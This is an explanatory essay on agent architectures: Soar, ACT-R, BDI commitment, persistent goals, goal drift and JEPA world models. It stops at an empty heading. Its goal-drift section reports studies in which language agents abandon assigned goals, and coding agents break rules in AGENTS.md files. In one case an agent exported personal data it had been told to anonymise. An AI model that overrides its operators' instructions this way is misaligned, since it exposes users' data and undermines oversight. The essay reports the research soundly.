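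If a Soar agent had no rules, its cycle would still run, but nothing would propose an operator, and the resulting substate would have no rules to work with either. According to the manual, Soar can't solve any problem until somebody adds procedural knowledge. Knowing that Soar runs on its own cycle therefore tells us almost nothing about what it will do.

### What comes to mind

ACT-R, an architecture for modelling human thought, also runs on rules. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) describes its knowledge as either declarative (facts) or procedural (rules). The rules respond to the contents of a few small buffers. According to Fan and Lan, when several rules match, ACT-R compares their utility, a number for how useful each one is. They say Soar instead opens a substate when it can't settle a choice.

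ACT-R also has a precise account of which facts an agent can recall, and how quickly. Every stored fact has a base-level activation, which rises with use and fades with time. In its standard form, the formula for fact *i* is:

$$B_i = \ln\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j^{-d}\right)$$

Here n is the number of times the agent has used the fact, t_j is the time since the j-th use, and d sets how fast memories fade. Suppose an agent used the fact "the dentist is closed on Wednesdays" 4, 25 and 100 minutes ago, and d is 0.5. The three terms are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so the activation is ln 0.8, or about −0.22. A fact it used only once, 4 minutes ago, has an activation of ln 0.5, or about −0.69, and is harder to recall. If the agent doesn't use the dentist fact for a week, its activation falls to about −3.5, and the agent may fail to recall it and propose a Wednesday appointment.

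The formula doesn't capture the spacing effect, people's tendency to remember things better when they spread out their practice. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) deals with this by giving each use its own weight, set so that activation returns to a fixed target a short time later. This also prevents a runaway loop in which an agent keeps recalling a fact because it has just recalled it. An agent that runs for weeks without supervision would presumably need similar protection.

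Soar borrowed base-level activation for its semantic memory and combines it with spreading activation, which favours facts linked to what is in working memory. In Laird's example, if the agent is canoeing, the concept of a river boosts the riverbank meaning of "bank" over the financial one. Designers of language agents have also borrowed the idea. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026), for example, ranks stored memories with a simplified version of the formula. In all these systems, a designer's formula affects what an agent considers before any goal or rule applies.

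Overlaps like this one led to the Common Model of Cognition, an abstract specification of what a humanlike architecture should contain. Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom published it in 2017, drawing on Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma. According to Soar's *Publications*, they and Andrea Stocco proposed an extension for metacognition in 2025 and have another paper on the subject in press.

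### What Soar has achieved

In 2022, after about 40 years of work on Soar, Laird rated it on 15 capabilities that he thought a general agent should have. He marked eight "yes", five "partial" and two "no".

Soar gets its good marks mostly for running reliably in changing surroundings. People have built Soar agents for more than 20 real robots. Laird estimates that an agent needs a decision cycle of about 50 milliseconds to keep up with the world, and Soar achieves this even with millions of items in its long-term memories. Soar agents have also run for 30 days, but Laird doesn't report what they accomplished, so those runs show only that Soar is stable.

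Soar got only a "partial" for language, because even its best language-using agent, Rosie, can't process unrestricted English. It also got a "partial" for learning. Rosie has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from a person's instructions, including the goal and legal moves of each and what a word like "captured" means in it. But Rosie started with a good deal of built-in knowledge, and Laird writes that it can't get very far without close human guidance. The two "no" marks were for a sense of self and common sense.

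Laird is assessing a system he created, so his ratings could be too kind. He recognizes this, and suggests that a harsher judge would mark many of the items "partial", because a few successful demonstrations don't show that a capability works across all tasks. He also admits that something essential still feels missing. He thinks it is the ability to "bootstrap", which means starting from the architecture and some innate knowledge and becoming capable across many tasks.

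In 1987, Newell and colleagues listed major capabilities that Soar still lacked, including planning deliberately, interacting with an external environment and acquiring new tasks automatically. By 2022, Soar agents could plan and control robots, but they still couldn't pick up new tasks on their own. Throughout that period, Soar could run its decision cycle without prompts and create its own subgoals. So the ability to reason unprompted isn't enough to make a narrow system broadly capable, though some advocates of cognitive AI seem to assume it is.

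People still use Soar for specialised control problems. Its publications page lists 2025 work on an underwater vehicle, cooperating drones and lane changes by autonomous cars. Some recent projects use a language model to fill in missing knowledge. In *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation system, a Soar agent consults a language model when it reaches an impasse. This is a sensible point to use the model, because the agent's own knowledge has run out. The risk is that chunking will compile a wrong answer into a rule, and the agent will then repeat the mistake without consulting the model again.

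### The bitter lesson

The best-known objection to hand-built structure comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but in the long run loses to search and learning, two general methods that can make use of more computation. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

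The history of Soar mostly supports this. TacAir-Soar, the simulated pilot, is the largest Soar system ever built, with more than 8,000 rules. It could fly all US tactical air missions for fixed-wing aircraft in simulation, but its rules would be of little use for laying a table. Soar's developers did not write down all of common sense or find a way for Soar to learn it, whereas language models acquired a great deal of it from training on text.

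Defenders of Soar can reply that the objection applies to the rules, not the architecture. Soar's mechanisms don't depend on the task, and they include search (in substates) and learning. The distinction is fair, but chunking mainly makes an agent faster at what it can already work out. Soar's other ways of learning take in new information from experience, but they still haven't produced the bootstrapping that Laird wants. A general method in Sutton's sense has to keep improving as it gets more computation, and Soar hasn't been shown to do so.

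Another reply is that symbolic methods can do a lot with very little computation. The best current evidence comes from AlexNot, a program that Nicky Case and Nora Danger built to solve the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of pixel grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. AlexNot uses evolutionary search, guided by hand-written detectors for basic patterns, to find short programs that reproduce the examples. People can read all of its reasoning.

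Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles for $0.000035 each. According to ARC Prize, the leading entries in the 2025 contest cost $0.20 a puzzle, about 5,700 times as much. Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won that contest, and the combined system scored 31.53%.

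| System | Method | ARC-AGI-2 score | Puzzles | Cost or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Symbolic search | 13.33% | Public evaluation | $0.000035 a puzzle |
| NVARC (2025 winner) | Neural network | 24.0% | Private evaluation | $0.20 a puzzle |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Both | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard | Contest hardware |
| Frieder's agents (2026) | Language model that writes and tests programs | 87.22% | Public leaderboard | Four L4 GPUs for twelve hours |

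Case and Danger describe AlexNot's score as on a par with the top three of 2025. Those three scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, so AlexNot is on a par only with third place. The private puzzles may also differ in difficulty from the public ones. For that reason, the combined system's lead of seven or eight points over NVARC only roughly measures what the symbolic part adds.

The rest of the field has also advanced quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 contest and that the best reached 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next winner scored 91.25% on the private puzzles and that four teams passed 85%. A neural network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than AlexNot and NVARC managed together. AlexNot shows that purely symbolic search can solve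 some unfamiliar puzzles for almost nothing, but not that it can compete on accuracy. Case and Danger themselves say that the field shouldn't return to purely symbolic AI.

It's also unclear which side of Sutton's argument AlexNot supports. Search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends, and only the pattern detectors are the kind of built-in knowledge he warns about. A thousand times more computation would still cost only 3.5 cents a puzzle. If AlexNot's score kept climbing with that much computation, Sutton could claim it as a success. If it stalled, the hand-written detectors would be a likely reason.

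The most persuasive reply is that symbols are useful even if people shouldn't write them by hand. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that use a language model to write small programs for each puzzle and then test them, so a neural network produces the symbolic part. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did something similar in ARC-AGI-3's games, where it wrote itself compact notes on the state of the game and on what each control did. Gary Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic models of the world, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), though he added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

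Marcus makes a good case that explicit symbols help with unfamiliar problems. But a trained model, not Astra's developers, wrote those notes and the rules in them when it needed them. That is much closer to what Sutton recommended than to how programmers build a Soar agent.

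## Goals that outlast a single task

The Soar agent in the blocks world halts when it finishes the tower, and its goal ends there. An agent that manages a calendar needs a goal that still affects what it does on Wednesday, when Tuesday's clashes are gone.

A persistent goal is a goal that is stored and keeps guiding behaviour after the current task ends. So the system has to hold the goal in some state that lasts from one task to the next. That state must also affect what the agent does later, including what work it takes up. Four other things can look similar:

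- A long task has one objective, which lapses when the task is done, however many hours that took.
- A stored memory is only information. "The dentist is closed on Wednesdays" helps the agent with whatever it is pursuing, but gives it nothing to pursue.
- A standing instruction, such as "never book anything before nine", restricts how the agent carries out requests. "No two appointments may overlap" is one too if the agent consults it only when its owner asks for something. It becomes a persistent goal once some mechanism keeps comparing the calendar with it and starts work when they differ.
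- A trained tendency, such as a habit of polite replies, lasts because it is in the model's weights. No separate record of it exists for anyone to read, edit or delete. The line is blurry, since a strong enough tendency would act much like a persistent goal that is hard to find.

Some agents already work on one request for ten hours. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 3D browser games from written specifications. The median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the agent, and about a quarter of the builds by the model Kimi K3 took more than eleven hours after an adjustment for output speed. The agent stops when the game is finished, and it has no persistent goal that would lead it to improve the game the next day. *Artificial Id* (2026) likewise distinguishes pursuing one supplied objective for days from keeping a state that influences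 activity after that objective is gone.

Suppose an agent writes a weekly spending report for a user who prefers to see the totals first. It changes one line in its settings, and every later report starts with the totals. Whether the agent has a persistent goal depends on why it made the change. If the user told it to, it carried out a short task and stored a standing instruction. If it made the change unasked, after noticing that she had rearranged the last three reports by hand, then a persistent goal, something like "her reports should suit her", was guiding it between reports.

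### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The best-developed account of how a machine could hold on to a goal comes from philosophy. Michael Bratman argued that a plan does more than record what a person wants. Once adopted, it governs later behaviour, and the person needs a special reason to give it up, according to the summary of his view in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*. Plans usually start out sketchy, and people fill in the details when the time comes. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applied this view to artificial agents, which also have limited time to think. In its architecture, a major role of plans is to limit how much further reasoning the agent does.

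Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff made the idea mathematically precise. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture* (1991), they represented the future as a tree of possible courses of events and gave intention equal status with belief. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. In *BDI Agents* (1995), they complained that the formal theories and the working systems had developed with little or no connection, and tried to join them.

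A delivery robot in an office building can illustrate the model. Its beliefs about the situation are that it is carrying a parcel for Ana on the fourth floor, a parcel for Ben is waiting downstairs, and the lift works. Its desires are the conditions it would bring about if it could, such as both parcels delivered and a full battery, and these may conflict. Beliefs and desires together generate options. A filter discards options that don't fit with what the robot has already settled on, and one that survives becomes an intention, such as taking Ana her parcel. The robot then stops weighing Ana's delivery against Ben's and holds the intention until a stated condition reopens the question, for example that Ana has her parcel, the lift has broken down, or she no longer wants the parcel.

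Choosing those conditions is the hard part. Say that each delivery takes five minutes of driving and that the robot has to stand still for ten seconds whenever it reconsiders on the way. Some people cancel just after it sets out. If the robot finds out, it heads for the next address, also five minutes away. If it doesn't, it drives to a locked door. Ignoring the time it takes to pick a new job on arrival, it completes this many deliveries an hour:

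| When the robot reconsiders | No cancellations | One in four cancelled | Half cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every 10 seconds of driving | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| After every minute of driving | 10.6 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| Only on arrival | 12.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| When a cancellation message arrives | 12.0 | 11.9 | 11.6 |

The robot that reconsiders most often spends about half its time standing still. The one that reconsiders least often is ideal when little changes, but when half the deliveries are cancelled, it wastes as many trips as it completes. The robot in the last row does best because it reconsiders only in response to news that could change its decision. But someone has to list that news in advance. With only cancellations on the list, this robot would drive past a person with a far more urgent parcel.

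### Bold and cautious agents

Researchers call an agent bold if it finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, and cautious if it reconsiders at every opportunity. David Kinny and Georgeff compared the two in 1991 in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent carries tiles to holes while objects appear and disappear. They found that commitment was useful. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and could score extra points by matching tiles to holes of the same shape.

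Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed at every rate. The advantage was small in slow worlds, rose to a peak and then shrank, and it was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest settings. Pollack attributes this pattern to two opposing effects. As the world speeds up, the agent has less time to waste on thinking, so the time that commitment saves matters more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so ignoring a good opportunity hurts it more.

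The robot's figures partly agree with the Tileworld results, since the stubborn robot beats the nervous one in every column. They differ on the quiet day, when stubbornness helps the robot most, because the robot is always short of time and an agent in a slow Tileworld is not. The best degree of commitment therefore depends on how fast the surroundings change and how much time thinking takes, so a designer can't determine it from the architecture alone. Tileworld is also deliberately artificial, so we can learn little about offices from its exact peak.

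Today's language agents have adopted only parts of this model. Persistent intention with reconsideration is one of five combinations of mechanisms that Fan and Lan did not find complete in any modern system they reviewed. Some hybrids of language models and BDI exist. But Fan and Lan use a five-level scale to rate how fully a system implements an older mechanism, and a stored record of an intention reaches only the third level because nothing in the system automatically acts on it.

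### Work between tasks

In August 2026, Dou, Jia and colleagues, mostly from Fudan University, proposed Pera, a design for agents that serve the same people for a long time. Their paper, *Agents in the Large*, bases the design on a distinction between two kinds of work. An episodic task produces a particular result for the user, such as this week's report. A lifecycle task maintains or improves something that later tasks depend on, such as the format of all future reports. A user who says "write this report, and use the same format from now on" is asking for both.

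This classification doesn't depend on who started the work. Correcting the spending report is a lifecycle task whether or not the owner asked for it, but the agent needs a persistent goal only when it makes the correction unasked. An agent could therefore carry out lifecycle tasks for years without having any persistent goal of its own.

Dou and colleagues also distinguish a long-horizon task from a long-lived setting. An agent that spends a week rewriting one program has a long-horizon task. An assistant that does five-minute jobs for the same office for a year works in a long-lived setting. That setting consists of the people, files, rules and past decisions whose effects carry over from job to job.

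Most agents observe their surroundings only while working on a task, so they miss changes that happen between tasks. Pera's sensors keep running between tasks and collect signals such as a new file, a user's correction or a tool that has started to fail. Other components combine these signals, because one failed call means little, but repeated failures after a website's redesign suggest that a stored procedure is out of date. A control component built on a language model then decides whether to create a lifecycle task.

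For example, an agent may keep failing to submit expense claims because the website has changed. The lifecycle task is to inspect the new site and revise the procedure, and it is complete when a test claim goes through. Before the new procedure replaces the old one, it is reviewed by trying it on the types of claim that used to work. If it fails, the agent restores the old version. This precaution is sensible because a bad change to a shared procedure would affect every later claim.

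In the paper's case study, a user develops an AI model in four stages on a shared computing cluster. The last stage trains a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some parts of the network process each token. Just before this stage begins, no task has failed, but the agent's monitoring is still set up for the earlier kind of work. Dou and colleagues describe what five designs would do. A-MEM, which has long-term memory, would store information about the earlier stages but use it only when a later task required it. ContextAgent, which tracks its surroundings, could warn the user. Pera would revise the monitoring before the new training started.

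These are deductions from the designs, since nobody ran the five systems on a cluster. The comparison uses categories that Dou and colleagues developed for Pera, which they call a "conceptual framework". The case study identifies a failure that better memory alone wouldn't prevent, but it gives no evidence that an agent built this way would notice the mismatch in practice or repair it correctly.

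### When behaviour drifts from the goal

Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned goal over a long run. With recent models, length alone rarely causes it. Bai and colleagues had a language model judge whether sampled operations from the game builds still served the task. The share that did was 96.1% for Kimi K3, 99.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, although the software had condensed each agent's record several times.

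On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan in only 91.4% of sampled operations in the last quarter of the run. Nearly all the departures still served the game, typically because someone had approved a change after the agent wrote the plan, so Bai and colleagues count them as adaptation. Testers have no standard way to judge whether a change is adaptation, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). An agent that changes its priorities may have taken in new intelligence or misread what its commander wanted.

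The agents in the game builds faced no pressure towards a different goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) added that pressure in *Technical Report*. They gave language agents a goal such as maximising profits, had them manage a simulated share portfolio for 30 quarters, and sent them emails and news articles that favoured cutting emissions. On a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. A more forceful prompt, with profit as their "one and only goal", removed nearly all of the drift.

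The forceful prompt worked less well when agents had to pursue one goal for a while and then return to another. All except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and they drifted more after a longer first phase. They were worse at selling shares that no longer suited the goal than at buying the right new ones. To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length, which produced much less drift. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier answers with random strings, drift increased with the number of such answers. The models may therefore have been copying the pattern of their past behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

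Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with newer models and measured drift at each step t like this:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{A_t - M_t}{T_t}\right)$$

Here A is the money in shares that suit the assigned goal, M is the money in shares that conflict with it, and T is the total budget. An agent with 80% of its budget in suitable shares and 20% in conflicting ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Over 30 steps, with ten runs per model, all the newer models stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations.

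Then the researchers let each model take over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Most models recovered much better in a second simulation, about the order of patients in an emergency room, so the size of the effect depends on the task. The portfolio result is still a bad sign for agents with persistent goals, which may run for months on a history that includes their own mistakes or those of a model they replaced. Menon and colleagues also warn that agents that resist drift may be harder to correct.

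Values from training can also override an instruction. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule in a text file called AGENTS.md. In one experiment the rule favoured speed over a security check, and comments in the code contained arguments for the check. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments contained arguments for speed, GPT-5 mini followed the rule far more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar bias towards security and privacy in other experiments. In one of those, Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite bias and exported personal data that it had been instructed to anonymise. The rules were somewhat contrived, but the comments were ordinary text that anyone with access to the code could have added.

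### Does a goal in a text file belong to the system?

An agent's goal can be a line in a file like AGENTS.md, which the control loop puts into every prompt. The goal may then seem to belong to whoever wrote the line, while the model merely reads it.

But the system includes the file and the loop as well as the model. If a goal stored in Soar or an intention stored in a BDI agent counts as the system's own, a line of English that serves the same function should too. Such a line can also direct what the agent does. Halfway through one experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the agent's instruction from maximising profits to minimising emissions without announcing the change, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal.

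Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, appears to offer even stronger evidence. His agent for ARC-AGI-3 games kept its plan in a store outside the language model. When he removed only that store, the agent's rate of abandoning the plan rose from 0 to 1. However, separate code worked out what the plan would have been, and the agent without the store never saw it, so it could hardly have followed it. The result also comes from a few runs of one game, and the agent completed no levels with or without the store. The experiment shows where the plan was kept, but not that the plan was the agent's own.

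The same rewriting experiment also supports the case against. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, and the record of past trades was a better guide to their behaviour than the current instruction. GPT-5 mini's behaviour in the security experiment also fitted its training better than its file. A Soar rule fires whenever its conditions match, but a language model can process a sentence and produce output that contradicts it. On this view, the line is an input that may or may not change the model's goal.

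This objection works for the models that ignored the text, but not for those that followed it. We can reasonably call a line of text the system's goal if behaviour follows the line when somebody edits it, and keeps following it when something else in the agent's surroundings favours another course. By the first condition, the same line in the same simulation was the system's goal with GPT-5.1 as the model, but not with Qwen3-235B. The owner of a long-running agent therefore can't assume that a new line in the file will change what the agent does, and may also have to restart it without its old record.

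## Planning with a learned model of the world

In some designs, a goal controls behaviour more directly than a line in a text file does. The agent has a function that scores situations, a world model that predicts the situation each action would lead to, and a search procedure that looks for the actions with the best predicted score. If someone edits the scoring function, the next search uses the new version.

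The best-known design of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist. His 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", proposed a complete cognitive architecture made of neural networks.

### The modules

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules, and the cost module has two parts. In the robot that delivers parcels around an office, they would do the following:

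- **Configurator.** It receives the task, such as taking Ana her parcel, and adjusts the other modules to suit it.
- **Perception.** It estimates the current state of the world from the sensors, keeping what matters for the task.
- **World model.** It fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what will happen next, including what would happen if the robot took certain actions.
- **Intrinsic cost.** This half of the cost module computes the robot's immediate "discomfort" as a single number, which might rise when the battery runs low or the robot bumps into somebody. It is hard-wired, so training can't change it.
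- **Critic.** The other half learns to predict future intrinsic cost. A robot far from its charger has no problem yet, but the critic can learn that one is coming.
- **Actor.** It proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
- **Short-term memory.** It stores the current and predicted states along with their costs.

Because all the modules are differentiable, the system can calculate how a small change in any input would alter the final cost. It can then trace a high predicted cost back to the action responsible and adjust that action, which is usually faster than trying alternatives at random.

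Much of this was a sketch. Meta AI listed several details that LeCun had yet to work out, including how to train the critic and how to build the configurator.

### Reacting and planning

The architecture has two ways of acting. In the reactive mode, the actor turns the current state straight into an action, as when the robot brakes because somebody has stepped in front of it. The planning mode takes longer. A set of slides on the paper by Wang, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, breaks it into steps:

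1. The perception module estimates the current state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that the sequence would produce.
4. The cost module computes a total cost for those states.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the cost, and repeats steps 3 to 5 until it settles on a cheap one.
6. The agent carries out the first action only, stores the result in memory and starts again.

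LeCun regards this search as a form of reasoning. It is laborious, and the agent can plan only one complex task at a time, so he proposes training the reactive mode on the results. After enough planned trips through a crowded lobby, the robot would cross it without planning. This resembles chunking in Soar, except that the robot would store the skill in a network's weights instead of a readable rule.

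### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun's proposed world model is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Suppose x is one second of video from the robot's camera and y is the next second. Encoders, which are neural networks, turn each clip into a list of numbers called a representation, s_x for the first and s_y for the second. A predictor then estimates s_y from s_x. The energy is the distance D between that estimate and the actual representation:

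$$E(x, y, z) = D\big(s_y,\ \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, z)\big)$$

Low energy means that y is a plausible continuation of x. The extra variable z represents whatever x leaves open, such as whether a man in the corridor will turn left or right. Varying z should move the prediction from one plausible future to another. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (November 2026) points out that earlier image and video JEPAs all used a fixed z, so they made only one prediction per input. The paper's own version makes varied predictions and also gives a measure of uncertainty that tends to be high where the predictions are wrong.

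A JEPA predicts representations because most of the detail in a video is unpredictable and irrelevant. A driver has to anticipate what the other cars will do, but not the position of every leaf on the trees beside the road. A model that must produce each pixel uses capacity on the leaves anyway. A JEPA's encoder can omit them from s_y, so the predictor doesn't have to guess them.

Unfortunately, the encoder could also leave out everything else and produce (0, 0) for every clip. The predictor could then always output (0, 0), and the energy would be zero whether the clip showed the robot stopping at a wall or passing through it. Researchers call this representation collapse. A planner with a collapsed world model can't choose between actions, because they all lead to the same predicted state.

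Developers have several ways to prevent it. Contrastive training shows the model mismatched pairs of clips and raises their energy, but it needs impractically many mismatches when representations are long. VICReg, the method LeCun favoured in 2022, adds one penalty when any number in the representation varies too little from clip to clip, and another when two of the numbers carry the same information. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) took the targets from a second encoder, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the first encoder's.

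A newer method, SIGReg, pushes the representations as a group towards a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread in every direction. It is part of the training objective of LeWorldModel, a small JEPA from March 2026, which *JEPA-x* (2026) gives as:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| g(Z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \right\|^2 + \beta\, \Omega(z)$$

The first term is the error in predicting the next representation z_{t+1} from recent ones, Z_t, and the action a_t. (Here z is a representation, not the extra variable above.) Ω is the SIGReg penalty, and β sets its weight. A penalty like this stops total collapse, but *AVL-JEPA* (2026) warns that a representation can still lose only the causal information, which a planner needs.

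### A plan in two steps

Once the world model works, planning means finding the sequence of T actions with the lowest total predicted cost:

$$\min_{a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}} \ \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t) \qquad \text{where} \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose the delivery robot's representation has only two numbers, metres along the corridor and metres to the left. It starts at (0, 0), and Ana's door is at (4, 0). The cost of a state is its distance from the door along the corridor plus its distance across it. A cleaning trolley blocks the middle of the corridor just past the two-metre mark.

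| Plan | Predicted state after step 1 | Cost | Predicted state after step 2 | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, straight on | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 0), stuck behind the trolley | 2 | 4 |
| Veer left, veer right | (2, 1) | 3 | (4, 0), at the door | 0 | 3 |
| Wait, straight on | (0, 0) | 4 | (2, 0) | 2 | 6 |

If the robot looked only one step ahead, it would go straight, because 2 is less than 3, and get stuck. It looks two steps ahead, so it veers left.

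It then discards the rest of the plan and looks again. Suppose its wheels slipped and it is at (1.5, 1). The old second step would leave it half a metre short of the door, but it searches again from its actual position, so the error doesn't carry over. Control engineers call this model predictive control, and they were using it with hand-built models decades before anyone trained a neural network to make the predictions.

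### What "not generative" means

LeCun told MIT Technology Review that "JEPA is not generative AI", according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). This is correct because JEPA training doesn't require the model to produce an image, and a typical JEPA has no component for turning representations back into images.

Language models also learn by predicting, so the shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning that *World Models* (2026), a survey, attributes to JEPA is narrower than it sounds. JEPA and language models differ in what they predict. Even that difference has become less clear, since the November 2026 JEPA trains on a bound on likelihood, a standard objective for generative models, and applies it to representations.

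Generative world models can also support planning, which contradicts the claim that generative models can only respond. The Dreamer systems, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learn compact states partly by reconstructing pixels from them, then train a policy on imagined sequences of those states. Dreamer therefore does most of its looking ahead in training and afterwards acts much like LeCun's reactive mode, while a JEPA planner usually searches when it acts. Other researchers have used a video generator in the same kind of search. A system can plan if some part of it compares predicted outcomes, and either a generative model or a JEPA can make those predictions.

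### The V-JEPA 2 robot experiments

Assran, LeCun and colleagues at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. First, they trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters to predict the representations of hidden patches in more than a million hours of internet video. Then they froze the encoder and trained a predictor that also takes actions as input, using under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people had operated remotely. The clips had no labels for the task or for which attempts succeeded.

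The team tested the resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. A person gave the system a photograph of the desired outcome, and the planner searched for the action whose predicted outcome had the representation closest to the photograph's. It sampled 800 candidate actions, kept the best, and sampled again around those, refining the choice ten times in all. The team compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, which imitates recorded human control, and Cosmos, a video generator that the team adapted for planning.

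| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos (second laboratory only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| Move a held cup | 15% | 75% | Not reported |
| Move a held box | 70% | 75% | Not reported |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action. Cosmos took four minutes, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates. At that rate, a single pick-and-place would have taken over an hour. V-JEPA 2-AC was about 150 times as fast per candidate, which is good evidence for LeCun's view that predicting pixels wastes effort. The success rates are less precise, since each comes from ten trials per laboratory. In the second laboratory, V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos did equally well at grasping the box.

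The arm's planning was also quite shallow. In the timed comparison, the planner looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the gripper at most about 13 centimetres. Looking one action ahead isn't enough to work out that the arm must grasp the cup before carrying it. People supplied that part of the plan as two extra photographs, one of the arm holding the cup and one of the cup near its destination. The software switched to the second photograph after four steps and to the final goal after ten more.

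Assran and colleagues acknowledge that longer plans are hard because prediction errors build up and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, and they tried several positions by hand before one worked.

### What the training recovers

In late May 2026, LeCun and his collaborators posted two papers that clarify what JEPAs can and can't yet do. In the first, a theoretical paper titled *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) asked when training recovers the quantities a planner needs from a camera's pixels, such as where things are and how fast they move.

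LeJEPA pulls the representations of related observations together and uses SIGReg to keep the whole set Gaussian. The result is provably a rotated or mirrored copy of the true quantities if those quantities are independent and Gaussian, and if each drifts randomly over time while staying correlated with its previous value. Rotating or mirroring leaves distances unchanged, so a planner that scores actions only by distances will choose the same actions as one given the true state.

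The proof works because distorted features are harder to predict. Let ρ be the correlation between a quantity's value now and its value a moment later. Any feature that the encoder computes from the quantities splits into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂ and onwards that add up to 1. The feature's own correlation over time is then:

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \ \le\ \rho$$

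If ρ is 0.9, an undistorted feature scores 0.9, while one that is half linear and half quadratic scores 0.45 + 0.405 = 0.855. Training increases the score, so it removes the distortion.

Klindt and colleagues also proved the converse, that within this class of worlds only Gaussian quantities give the guarantee. The restriction matters in practice. The encoder's score for recovering the joint angles of a simulated two-jointed arm reached 0.95, where 1 is perfect, when the arm's positions followed a Gaussian distribution, but never exceeded 0.5 on recordings of the same arm pursuing goals. This is awkward for robotics, because robots are meant to pursue goals. Klindt and colleagues recommend training on something closer to random exploration.

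Later papers have tried to relax the conditions. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) deals with quantities such as joint angles, which wrap around after a full turn, and finds that the target distribution should match their geometry. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) shows that a model can predict accurately without recovering the causes of its observations, and that including the agent's actions can fix this under certain assumptions.

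### Where current models are brittle

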